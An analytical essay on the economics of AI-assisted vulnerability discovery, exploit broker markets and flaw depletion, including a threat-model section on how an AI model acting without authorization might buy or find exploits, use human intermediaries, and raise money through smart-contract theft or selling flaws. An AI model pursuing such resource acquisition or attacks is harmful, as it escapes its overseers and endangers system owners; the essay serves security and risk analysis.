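A thousand runs for $20,000 come to an average of $20 each. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, the expected cost of finding it is $20 ÷ 0.001, or $20,000. Someone with $50 could afford two average runs, which would give them a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Even paying for all thousand runs would leave a 37 per cent chance of missing the flaw, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

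One success is also weak evidence of the true value of p. If only one run in 3,000 finds the flaw, a batch of a thousand still has a 28 per cent chance of including a success, and the expected cost of finding the flaw would be $60,000. This assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is a simplification, because Anthropic started its copies on different files. A second searcher who knew the right file could avoid most of the cost, but the right file is, again, known only in hindsight.

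The same search can be worth its price to a defender but not to an attacker. The $20,000 covered all the findings, so if there were 40, each cost $500 on average. OpenBSD's developers can use all 40, because every repair improves their system. An attacker who wanted to take control of an OpenBSD machine would apparently have got nothing for the money, because the most serious flaw only causes a crash.

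Searching other targets cost similar amounts. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. Building exploits is a separate expense. Anthropic had the model build two from Linux flaws that were already public, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000. These figures exclude salaries for the people who designed the searches and payments to the contractors who checked the reports.

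### A $25 exploit for WordPress

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, reported a much lower price for a more valuable result. His target was WordPress, free software that runs a large share of the world's websites. He writes in the company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026; RCE means remote code execution) that he used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model available by subscription, and told it to work with four agents for at least six hours.

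According to the model's report, a stranger could read a WordPress site's database by combining two flaws. Kues doubted this because WordPress is among the most heavily defended programs. He set up an ordinary copy on his own server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. It printed the address within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether this access could lead to control of the whole site, and about four hours later the model had extended the attack to do that. The full exploit chain, now called wp2shell, needed no password or added plug-ins.

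These were errors of logic, which Address Sanitizer does not detect. The stolen email address confirmed them instead. If a searcher can name an outcome that should be impossible, and has a copy of the program to test, producing that outcome proves the flaw is real. Errors of logic in widely available software are therefore easier to confirm than the general rule suggests. This method helps less with a program that runs only on its owner's server, where an outsider can't experiment in private.

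Kues calculated the cost from his subscription, which was $200 a month. The work used half of one week's allowance:

$200 ÷ 4 × ½ = $25

The $25 is therefore a share of a flat fee, and the same amount of computing might have cost more if Kues had bought it by the unit. The figure also leaves out nearly all the work he did himself.

Kues chose the target, WordPress, which was worth attacking because so many people use it. He also knew what a valuable flaw in it would look like. He based his instructions on ones OpenAI had published for a mathematical problem and added conditions from experience. One was that the attack had to work against a typical website, because he had seen models "cheat" by assuming settings that hardly anyone uses. A beginner might have accepted an exploit that worked on almost no real websites.

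Kues spent the next day working out how the exploit worked and writing a report for WordPress. He says that understanding the exploit chain took him much longer than it took the model to write it. A criminal could skip the report but would still have to test the exploit on a real installation.

The largest omission is probably the cost of failed searches. Kues describes one search that worked, but other people with the same subscription may have searched other programs, or WordPress itself, and found nothing worth publishing. If a hundred people spent $25 each and only one succeeded, that one success would have cost $2,500 in total.

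As a rough estimate, if each search also took $1,000 of an expert's time, it would cost $1,025, about forty times the figure Kues gives. The $500,000 broker's price in his title would then pay for 487 searches, so selling the exploit would still be profitable unless fewer than about one search in 490 succeeded. The weak point in this estimate is the $500,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says only that brokers would "reportedly" pay up to that much, and Kues gave his findings to WordPress rather than selling them.

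Two security firms, Calif and Hacktron, independently reproduced the full exploit chain, and WordPress issued fixes on 17 July and took the rare step of forcing automatic updates. But the $25 figure and the description of how Kues and the model divided the work come from Kues's own account. His company stands to gain from a striking story, though it has also described his part in the work fairly fully.

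Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within hours of the fix. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC on the day of the fix and the first clear attempt at an attack to 23:42. Searchlight Cyber was still withholding the details, so these attackers were presumably working from the fix. Public exploit code followed over the next two days. Wordfence recorded attempted attacks but not how many sites were compromised. Kues puts the number of WordPress installations above 500 million, but the full chain works only on versions 6.9 and 7.0, so fewer were at risk.

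Kues found wp2shell before any attacker is known to have used it. A criminal with the same subscription might have kept it secret, leaving WordPress with no fix to send out.

### What criminals have done

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believe criminals developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it together against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The flaw was again a logic error, because the developer had written an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. An attacker still needed a valid username and password to use the exploit.

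The analysts had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. Their evidence is mostly the style of the code. It was laid out like a textbook example, was full of the explanatory notes that models tend to write, and contained a severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that models are good at spotting this kind of contradiction, which is consistent with its conclusion but doesn't prove it.

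According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals made errors in using the exploit that probably hampered the attack. Google also told the tool's makers about the flaw, which "may have prevented" the attack. The criminals had a real flaw and a program that could exploit it, but the program was perhaps not reliable enough to attack many different machines. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says criminals favour mass attacks because extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, which makes it hard to use a zero-day quietly for long. They do better to use it everywhere at once, which leaves them little chance to correct mistakes.

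The case was unusual for its time. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about misuse of AI and concluded that attackers use models to speed up their work but "rarely for novel attacks". These reports mainly cover what the companies can see, so they may miss attackers who run models on private computers.

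### Eleven minutes, after a day of failure

In November 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reported after an investigation that a hacker's AI agents had found a zero-day on their own. The hacker used Cairn, a free program that sets AI agents to work towards a goal, and had left its control panel on the internet without a password, so Amazon's investigators could read the agents' instructions and records.

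Zorz (2026) describes the attack in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. On 8 September, the operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. They spent about 16 hours on one database server and failed. At another university, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of user names and passwords over six hours, and failed again. They then found MONAI Label, a program researchers use to label medical scans. Within about 11 minutes of starting to map its functions, they were using a previously unknown flaw to write files to the server.

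The 11 minutes cover only the part that worked, as does the $50 for the OpenBSD run. The two failures took at least 22 hours, or 120 times as long. The agents could keep going for that long, whereas a person who had failed for a whole day might have given up or stopped to sleep.

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* also overstates the agents' speed. They gained full control of the server only in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The target was also easy. MONAI Label requires no login unless its owner turns that feature on, its latest version dated from 2024, and the flaw was a missing check on where an uploaded file would go. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports a similar limit. Google tracks Cairn and several rival programs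 and finds that they can identify relatively simple flaws. Finding a flaw in a little-used research program is much easier than finding one in WordPress or Firefox, but it still put the universities' data at risk.

Outsiders have confirmed the flaw. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that MONAI Label's maintainers acknowledged it and corrected their source code in October, then released a repaired version on 22 November. Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) adds that the flaw is now on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and that the government has told its agencies to patch it.

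The remaining claims depend on Amazon's word. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because its investigators found no earlier warning, fix or mention of it, according to IBTimes UK. Its account of how independently the agents worked is based on records that others can't examine. Amazon says the operator chose the targets and the goal, and later intervened in one session to direct the agents to a second university's network. It believes the same flaw gave access to that network but hasn't confirmed this, and it links the operator to China with only moderate confidence. Amazon sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its evidence is stronger than Google's was in May, because Amazon had the agents' own records of the search, while Google had to infer AI's role from the style of a finished program.

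In the same month, Google said it had for the first time seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in "without a human in the loop". Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the system worked from fixes that software makers had already published, so its targets were n-days. An AI that starts from a fix has only the changes and the notes on them to read, rather than the whole program it would have to search for a zero-day. Fully automated attacks have also failed against known flaws. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A hacker's AI system picked out vulnerable machines by itself but failed to break in, while the hacker worked by hand elsewhere.

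Hultquist told SiliconANGLE in May that for every zero-day that investigators can trace to AI there are "probably many more". That is consistent with Google's totals, which TechRadar reports as at least eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. But the totals don't separate flaws that models found from flaws that people found, and they would also rise if investigators got better at noticing attacks.

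## Buying an exploit and finding the money

An attacker who can't find a usable flaw may be able to buy an exploit from someone who has. Governments have done this for years, and a small industry supplies them. To do the same, an AI model would need a willing seller and a source of money.

### Buyers, brokers and sellers

In the most open part of the trade, many software makers pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a flaw to them privately so that it can be fixed. Sales (2018), in *Privatizing Cybersecurity*, found that low prices and high transaction costs held this market back. The top rewards have since grown. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, reports that Apple raised its maximum for a full exploit chain to $2 million in 2025. Ellis founded Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, so he knows the trade firsthand but also has a stake in it.

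An *exploit broker* buys exploits from researchers and resells them to customers who want to use them, so the software's maker doesn't hear of the flaw. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on anonymous interviews with brokers, security researchers and heads of hacking companies. Some interviewees described chains of brokers in which each adds 10 to 15 per cent to the price. After three resales, an exploit that started at $500,000 would cost between $665,500 and about $760,000.

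The final customers in these chains are mainly governments and the spyware companies that supply them. Lawfare explains that many American agencies have a legitimate use for such tools but lack the size or skills to build their own. This dependence on suppliers is serious enough that *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) asks whether the United States has the supply chain for the cyber operations it wants to conduct.

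Criminals often pay nothing for exploits. *Dark deals*, a study of the underground market, lists free demonstration code and paid listings on hidden marketplaces among their sources. They can also get expensive exploits later. Google traced a kit of iPhone exploits called Coruna to several groups, including financially motivated criminals operating from China, and suspects there is a "second hand" market in zero-day exploits, though nobody knows how the kit changed hands. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that the kit could steal cryptocurrency wallets but doesn't work on the latest iPhone software.

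### Four goods with four prices

Ellis argues that most confusion about prices comes from treating different goods as one. He distinguishes between a bare flaw, a working component of an attack, a full chain, and access to a victim. The table applies this distinction to Marlow. Some of the table's figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices.

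| What the buyer gets | At Marlow | A published figure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare flaw | Knowing that a certain photograph crashes the shop program | Varies by software maker | Reward programmes |
| A working component | A photograph that gives control of the shop program | $95,000 for a Windows component, 2014 | Leaked company emails |
| A full chain | Control of the whole server | Up to $7 million for an iPhone, 2024 | A broker's offer |
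| Access | A working password, or the customer list itself | $10,000 to $75,000 per email account | US prosecutors' claims about the Chinese company i-Soon |

Someone who buys access doesn't care how the seller got in. A stolen password, an n-day and a zero-day are worth the same to the buyer if they all give access to the same mailbox.

The same exploit can attract different offers. When the American researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit, one US agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Miller published the figures in 2007.

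The price also depends on whether the seller promises not to sell it to anyone else. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid $45,000 for an exploit without that promise, half at once and the rest over the next two months. Spreading the payments protects the buyer, because an exploit may stop working once someone else's use of it reveals the flaw.

### Offers and sales

The compilation ranks prices by strength of evidence. Sales confirmed in court come first, then leaked contracts and government statements. The most famous prices are brokers' published offers, which rank well below these. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, $5 million for an Android one, and $9 million for one that works through a text message with no action by the victim. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million.

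A published offer commits the broker to very little, because it gives only the most the broker might pay for an exploit that meets every condition. A large number attracts researchers whatever the broker ends up paying.

A buyer that advertises large payouts for exploits may not have the money. Krebs on Security (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a Virginia company that advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million. Jacob Wohl runs it, and its records lead to the address of his longtime associate Jack Burkman. Both men are convicted felons who had earlier set up fake intelligence companies. Wohl told Krebs that he had about 40 employees and worked on government contracts, but he gave no specifics, and a contracting database showed no direct government work. Krebs reports no confirmed purchase by the company.

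The compilation claims that brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum, but it doesn't give the data behind the range. In the leaked Hacking Team deals, negotiation cut the price of the Windows component in the table from $150,000 to $95,000, and that of an Adobe Reader exploit from $100,000 to $80,500. These discounts are from sellers' asking prices, though, so they are weak evidence of how far brokers' payments fall below their advertised maximums.

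### Eight tools from Trenchant

The best record of recent prices comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, a former executive at Trenchant. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The Department of Justice announced his prison sentence on 24 February 2026 in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

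Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the terms of the sales, citing court documents. Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each tool. The first contract was worth about $240,000, one from December 2023 was worth $2 million, and the last, from June 2025, provided for $300,000 followed by two payments of $100,000. The broker generally paid only after confirming that the code worked, and it owed more if the code kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

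The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, an average of over $500,000 per component. The documents confirm only that Williams received more than $1.3 million. Ellis and the compilation both divide $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit, and contrast this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The $1.3 million includes only the upfront payments that the documents confirm. Williams was also selling components, while the $20 million was for complete smartphone exploit chains. The $2 million contract was consistent with a reward that the broker had advertised three months earlier. So a broker can sign a contract at the price it advertised, though the contract doesn't show that the seller collected the full amount.

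Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that the Russians had resold it. He then sold them at least one more tool.

### Would anyone sell to an AI?

None of these documented sales had an AI model as the buyer, so the best guide is how sales between people work. The main difficulty is that an exploit is information, so a buyer can't be sure it works before seeing it and may no longer need to pay afterwards. Williams sent his code first and trusted the broker, Operation Zero, to pay. That made some sense because the broker had a public name and wanted more tools from him. An unknown AI buyer would have no such reputation, so a seller would probably ask for the money first. The model could test the code within minutes of receiving it, but only after paying.

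A fraudulent seller would also have little to fear, since a model acting without authorization can't sue or go to the police. Brokers manage this risk among themselves by relying on people they know. Roberts and colleagues describe a trade that runs on reputation and word of mouth, and Ellis says much the same about the most expensive part of the market. Wohl asked people at a security conference about buying their research, and one of them described this to Krebs as pestering. A careful seller may suspect that an unknown buyer offering millions online is a fraudster or a police officer.

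An AI buyer would also have trouble ensuring that an exploit was exclusive. Roberts and colleagues heard that some intermediaries sell the same exploit to several customers, who may learn of it only when a software maker repairs the flaw. A government that discovers this can take its business elsewhere, but a one-time buyer has no future business to withhold.

Sanctions narrow the choice of sellers further. On the day Williams was sentenced, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and several associates. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first use of a law against stealing American trade secrets. Sanctions can deter the people an AI attacker has to deal with, even though the AI itself has no passport or property. Operation Zero's stated policy is another limit. Halcyon's *Russian Operation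 Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the broker says it sells only to Russian entities, although US officials say it passed some of Williams's tools to at least one unauthorized user.

A human intermediary would remove many of these obstacles, and most scenarios in which an AI buys things assume one. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, AI systems recruit people to hold property for them. The exploit trade already serves customers who don't appear under their own names. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. A person buying for an AI might look to the seller like any other middleman, and might not know who the real customer was.

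But the model would then have to depend on the intermediary, who could keep the money, inflate the price or go to the police. Criminals have long had trouble finding reliable accomplices, and skill at reading code doesn't solve that problem.

### Where the money could come from

The most direct way to make money from software flaws is to exploit them in *smart contracts*. These programs hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one may be able to take the money straight from it. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, December 2025) reports a test of ten models on copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed. Together the models exploited about half of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million.

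Some of those thefts were public before the models finished training, so they could have learned from accounts of them. On contracts that attackers robbed only after the models' training data ended, the models' simulated thefts totalled $4.6 million. In a harder test on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 found two new flaws and could have taken $3,694, at a computing cost of $3,476.

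The difference is $218, so a model would need about 92 equally successful searches to save $20,000, and nearly 2,300 to save $500,000. Better or cheaper models would increase the margin, while competition from other thieves would reduce it. Anthropic took no real money, so the result leaves out the work of keeping and spending stolen funds while their owners look for them.

Later models are much better at the attack itself. In February 2026 OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, published EVMbench, which includes a test in which models try to drain funds from contracts on a private blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored a little over 70 per cent, compared with about a third for GPT-5, released six months earlier. Auditors had already found flaws in all the contracts, so the scores don't measure how many sound contracts a thief would have to search before finding a flawed one.

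The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025. It measures the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive without help, including obtaining resources. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. In the tests, models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and other financial services require. Newer models may do better than these early 2025 results.

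An AI could also earn the money through honest work. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with people to restock the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts. Newer models with better tools later made a profit in most weeks. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Only the office shop involved real money, and its customers worked for Anthropic, which built the model.

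A model that can find valuable flaws might also sell them. Anonymity is less of a problem for a seller than for a buyer, because the buyer can test the exploit. Williams sold under a false name for three years, and it isn't clear whether Operation Zero ever knew who he was. He was still caught, and the court ordered him to forfeit a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. A model with exploits to sell may be able to raise enough money to buy someone else's, but it has less need to if it can find its own.

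### Search or buy

Suppose a model has $500,000 to spend on getting an exploit for a particular program. It could pay a broker or search for a flaw itself. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost about $20,000, so the budget would pay for about 25 searches of that size. The $7 million that Crowdfense offered for an iPhone exploit chain would pay for about 350.

As with single runs, the average cost of a success is the cost of one search divided by q, the probability that the search produces the exploit the model needs. At $20,000 per search, searching costs the same on average as buying when q equals $20,000 divided by the asking price.

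| Price of the exploit | Searches for the same money | Success rate at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| $162,500 (confirmed average at Trenchant) | about 8 | 12.3% |
| $500,000 (reported for WordPress) | 25 | 4% |
| $7 million (offered for an iPhone chain) | 350 | 0.3% |

The last row makes searching look more favourable than it is, because a phone chain needs several flaws. If it needs five, the budget for each is $1.4 million, which would pay for 70 searches and give a break-even rate of about 1.4 per cent. The table also doesn't show the real success rates, and the OpenBSD search itself would count as a failure for an attacker who wanted control of the machine.

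An average also doesn't show the risk of getting nothing. If each search has a 4 per cent chance of success, a model that pays for 25 searches still has a 36 per cent chance of finding no exploit (0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36). Buying avoids this risk only if the seller is honest. If half of all sellers keep the money and send nothing useful, the average cost of a real $500,000 exploit doubles to $1 million, and searching becomes cheaper than buying at any success rate above 2 per cent.

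Searching for flaws also costs a machine almost nothing when it uses computers it already controls. It can keep whatever else it finds, and it doesn't have to reveal its interest in the target to anyone. A model that is good at finding flaws therefore usually has more reason to search than to buy. A weaker model would gain more from buying an exploit, but would also find it harder to raise the money and judge what it was buying.

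Buying would still make sense if a model had no copy of the target to test, as with a specialised industrial device, or had to act within days. A seller may also have already spent months making an exploit reliable. Exploits for some useful targets are also cheaper. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* argues that flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between company networks and the internet, are cheap for the access they give. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, but it also runs a large reward programme and has seen many of these flaws.

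Access itself may be the cheapest thing an attacker can buy. Ellis puts the price of taking over a cloud account at about $5,000 but gives no source. He also cites data from the security company Mandiant in which attackers first got in with stolen passwords in 16 per cent of cases and with exploits in 33 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* says that even experienced intelligence organisations still mainly use exploits for known flaws rather than zero-days.

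Marlow's customer list alone would not justify the expense, since a thief could sell it for $500. But many shops use the same program. If an exploit for it cost $50,000 and each shop's list sold for $500, the thief would recover the cost after stealing a hundred lists.

### Have models changed the prices?

If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, exploits should become cheaper too, at least for programs that models search well. They may also lose value sooner, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw. But software makers' improving defences push prices up, since a chain for a well-protected phone now needs more components than it did a few years ago. Ellis concludes that the market is splitting into very expensive chains and cheap tools, with less in between.

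The price lists fit that description but don't show that AI caused it. Ellis points out that Zerodium, once the best-known broker, cut its offer for one kind of iPhone exploit chain from $1.5 million to $1 million because it had too many, while Crowdfense and Operation Zero later raised their highest offers to two or three times the 2019 level. Zerodium made the cut in 2019, when no language model could have produced the surplus. Ellis also cites a system that reproduces known flaws for $2.77 each, but that is the cost of reproducing a flaw, not the sale price of an exploit.

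Confirmed sales can't settle the matter yet, because the last Trenchant contract dates from June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the details of a sale can take years to become public. In 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth, a company that later became part of Trenchant, $900,000 for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A senator mentioned the price at a hearing in 2017, but the press did not identify Azimuth as the seller until 2021.

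## Whether the flaws in a program can be used up

An exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker finds and repairs the flaw it uses, whatever the attacker paid. If makers could repair every flaw, attackers would have nothing to find or buy. Mozilla expects to reach that point with Firefox. The opposite view, that large programs contain far too many flaws to repair them all, is based on a calculation from 2001.

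### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson supposes that a large program such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test the program for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, gets 10 million hours of testing a year because he has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software.

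With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one in a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 1 per cent chance that he has found Paddy's bug.

Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in a year, with a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's bug was among them. Under his assumptions, that would take 100 million hours of testing, and he gives Brian only 10 million a year. Correcting the error strengthens his argument. He thought Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. With 10 million hours a year, Brian's chance of having found it by then is still below 10 per cent.

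Anderson considered three escapes from what he called a "statistical trap".

- Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 helpers, and their combined effort is still a hundredth of Brian's.
- One repair might remove a large number of bugs, for example if a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, prevented a common kind of error.
- Designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the developers they wanted to attract.

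### What cheaper searching changes

AI models in effect give both sides more hours of testing. If M is the average time needed to find a particular bug, the chance that someone who tests for D hours has found it is

1 − e^(−D/M)

The table gives Paddy and Brian the same speed-up and keeps Anderson's other assumptions.

| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Bugs that only Paddy has |
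|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.05 |

This is the same rise and fall as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In Anderson's example, though, both sides have to search a hundred times harder before further searching starts to help the defender.

Having fewer bugs helps Brian in a different way, by making Paddy search longer to find one. If the program has 100 bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy has one chance in 10,000 of finding any of them in a year. Brian's chance of having found a particular bug is still 1 per cent. A thousandfold speed-up for both would raise Paddy's chance to about 10 per cent, but Brian would almost certainly find all 100 bugs in the same year.

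Anderson also assumed that different testers find different bugs. Suppose instead that Paddy and Brian use the same model, and that it finds the same bugs first for everyone. Paddy's bug is then at the top of Brian's list, and Brian has it too. If nine in ten of Paddy's finds come from this shared list and the rest are random, Brian's chance of having any one of them is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901

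or about 90 per cent. If Paddy has a model that nobody else can use, the chance may fall back towards 1 per cent.

Vlcek says in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that a defender who asks the same public model the same question as the attacker gets only "a tie", and that the findings of different search tools barely overlap. He gives no figures, and he writes for AISLE, which sells such a tool. Even a tie would be a great improvement on Brian's 1 per cent, provided the defender searches first.

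### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The *rediscovery rate* is the share of flaws known to one party that someone else finds independently in a given time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year, and that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and an encryption library. It estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of them were found by at least two people within a year.

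If an attacker held 100 zero-days, after a year about 94 would still be unknown to anyone else by Ablon and Bogart's estimate, and 80 to 85 by Herr and colleagues' estimate. Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, so they missed any that were kept secret. Herr and colleagues relied on flaws reported to software makers. The people who report flaws often search the same popular programs for the same rewards, so they may find the same flaws more often than an intelligence service and a software maker would.

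In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether searching uses up a program's flaws by tracing 140 that were reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. About 62 per cent were already in the code at the start of that period, and half of those took more than two and a half years to be found. But reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, as they would if the flaws were running out.

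Twenty years later, Mythos Preview produced several dozen findings in OpenBSD. The 27-year-old flaw was in a feature added in 1998, around the start of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. The decline they measured may have been real, but it could only reflect flaws that the people and tools of that time could find.

AI also makes the older studies' estimates of rediscovery less reliable, because many people can now run the same search in the same week. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program and code library used in billions of devices. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he lists duplicate reports among his team's problems, since more than one person runs the same tools. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, says he is tempted to assume that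 others can easily find any flaw a language model has found, and so to stop trying to keep such flaws secret while developers prepare a fix.

The largest recent figure for rediscovery, where different people find the same flaw, is ambiguous. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and found 948 distinct flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), by the end of the ten-day project developers had already patched 61 of these, were preparing patches for 43, and were discussing 299 in public. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* also counts the 61 among OpenAI's findings. But Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) takes the same flaws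 to be separate ones that other people had found, which would mean no rediscovery.

On the first reading, others knew of up to 43 per cent of the flaws within ten days. OpenAI was also sending in reports, so some of that 43 per cent may have come from OpenAI itself. If only the 61 patched flaws were found independently, the rate would be 6.4 per cent in ten days, slightly more than Ablon and Bogart estimated for a whole year.

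Overlap can also help to estimate how many flaws are left. Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the maker of Marlow's shop program runs two unrelated tools, which find 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common. The estimate is 100 flaws, of which the tools have found 58. If the tools instead used the same model, they might have 24 flaws in common. The estimate would then be 50, with only four left to find, although the program would be no safer. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that a search is nearly complete.

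### Record numbers of fixes

Software makers have repaired far more flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year. NDTV (2026) gives these totals:

| Maker | Security fixes in 2025 | Security fixes in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Chrome for computers) | 270 | 3,686 (January to October) |
| Microsoft | 1,209 | 4,265 |
| Oracle | 1,379 | 3,561 |

NDTV attributes much of the increase to AI but says nobody knows exactly how much. The security company VulnCheck credited 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, and other counts vary widely.

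These totals are good news for anyone who installs the fixes, but they don't show how many flaws remain. A software maker that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws even if the stock is shrinking, so we would need to know the number of flaws found per unit of effort. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any previous full year, so at least its total was not yet levelling off.

What counts as one flaw also varies. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla's security notice for that version has only 41 entries, three of which bundle many memory errors. A software maker could raise or lower its total just by grouping flaws differently.

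Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox shortly before. According to The Next Web, it covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla treated 22 as security flaws, 14 of them high severity. The newer model then found 271 flaws, about twelve times as many, so the first search had missed most of them. If a still stronger model, given at least as much effort, found far fewer than 271, that would support Mozilla's prediction that defenders can find them all.

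### Searching curl again and again

If a program's flaws are finite and defenders have found most of them, a stronger model should find few more. curl comes closest to a test of this because it is small, with about 176,000 lines of code compared with more than 40 million in the Linux kernel, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results of each search for flaws.

| When | Who or what searched | Result |
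|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Tools from ZeroPath and AISLE | 809 possible problems, about 15% real |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, 1 confirmed |
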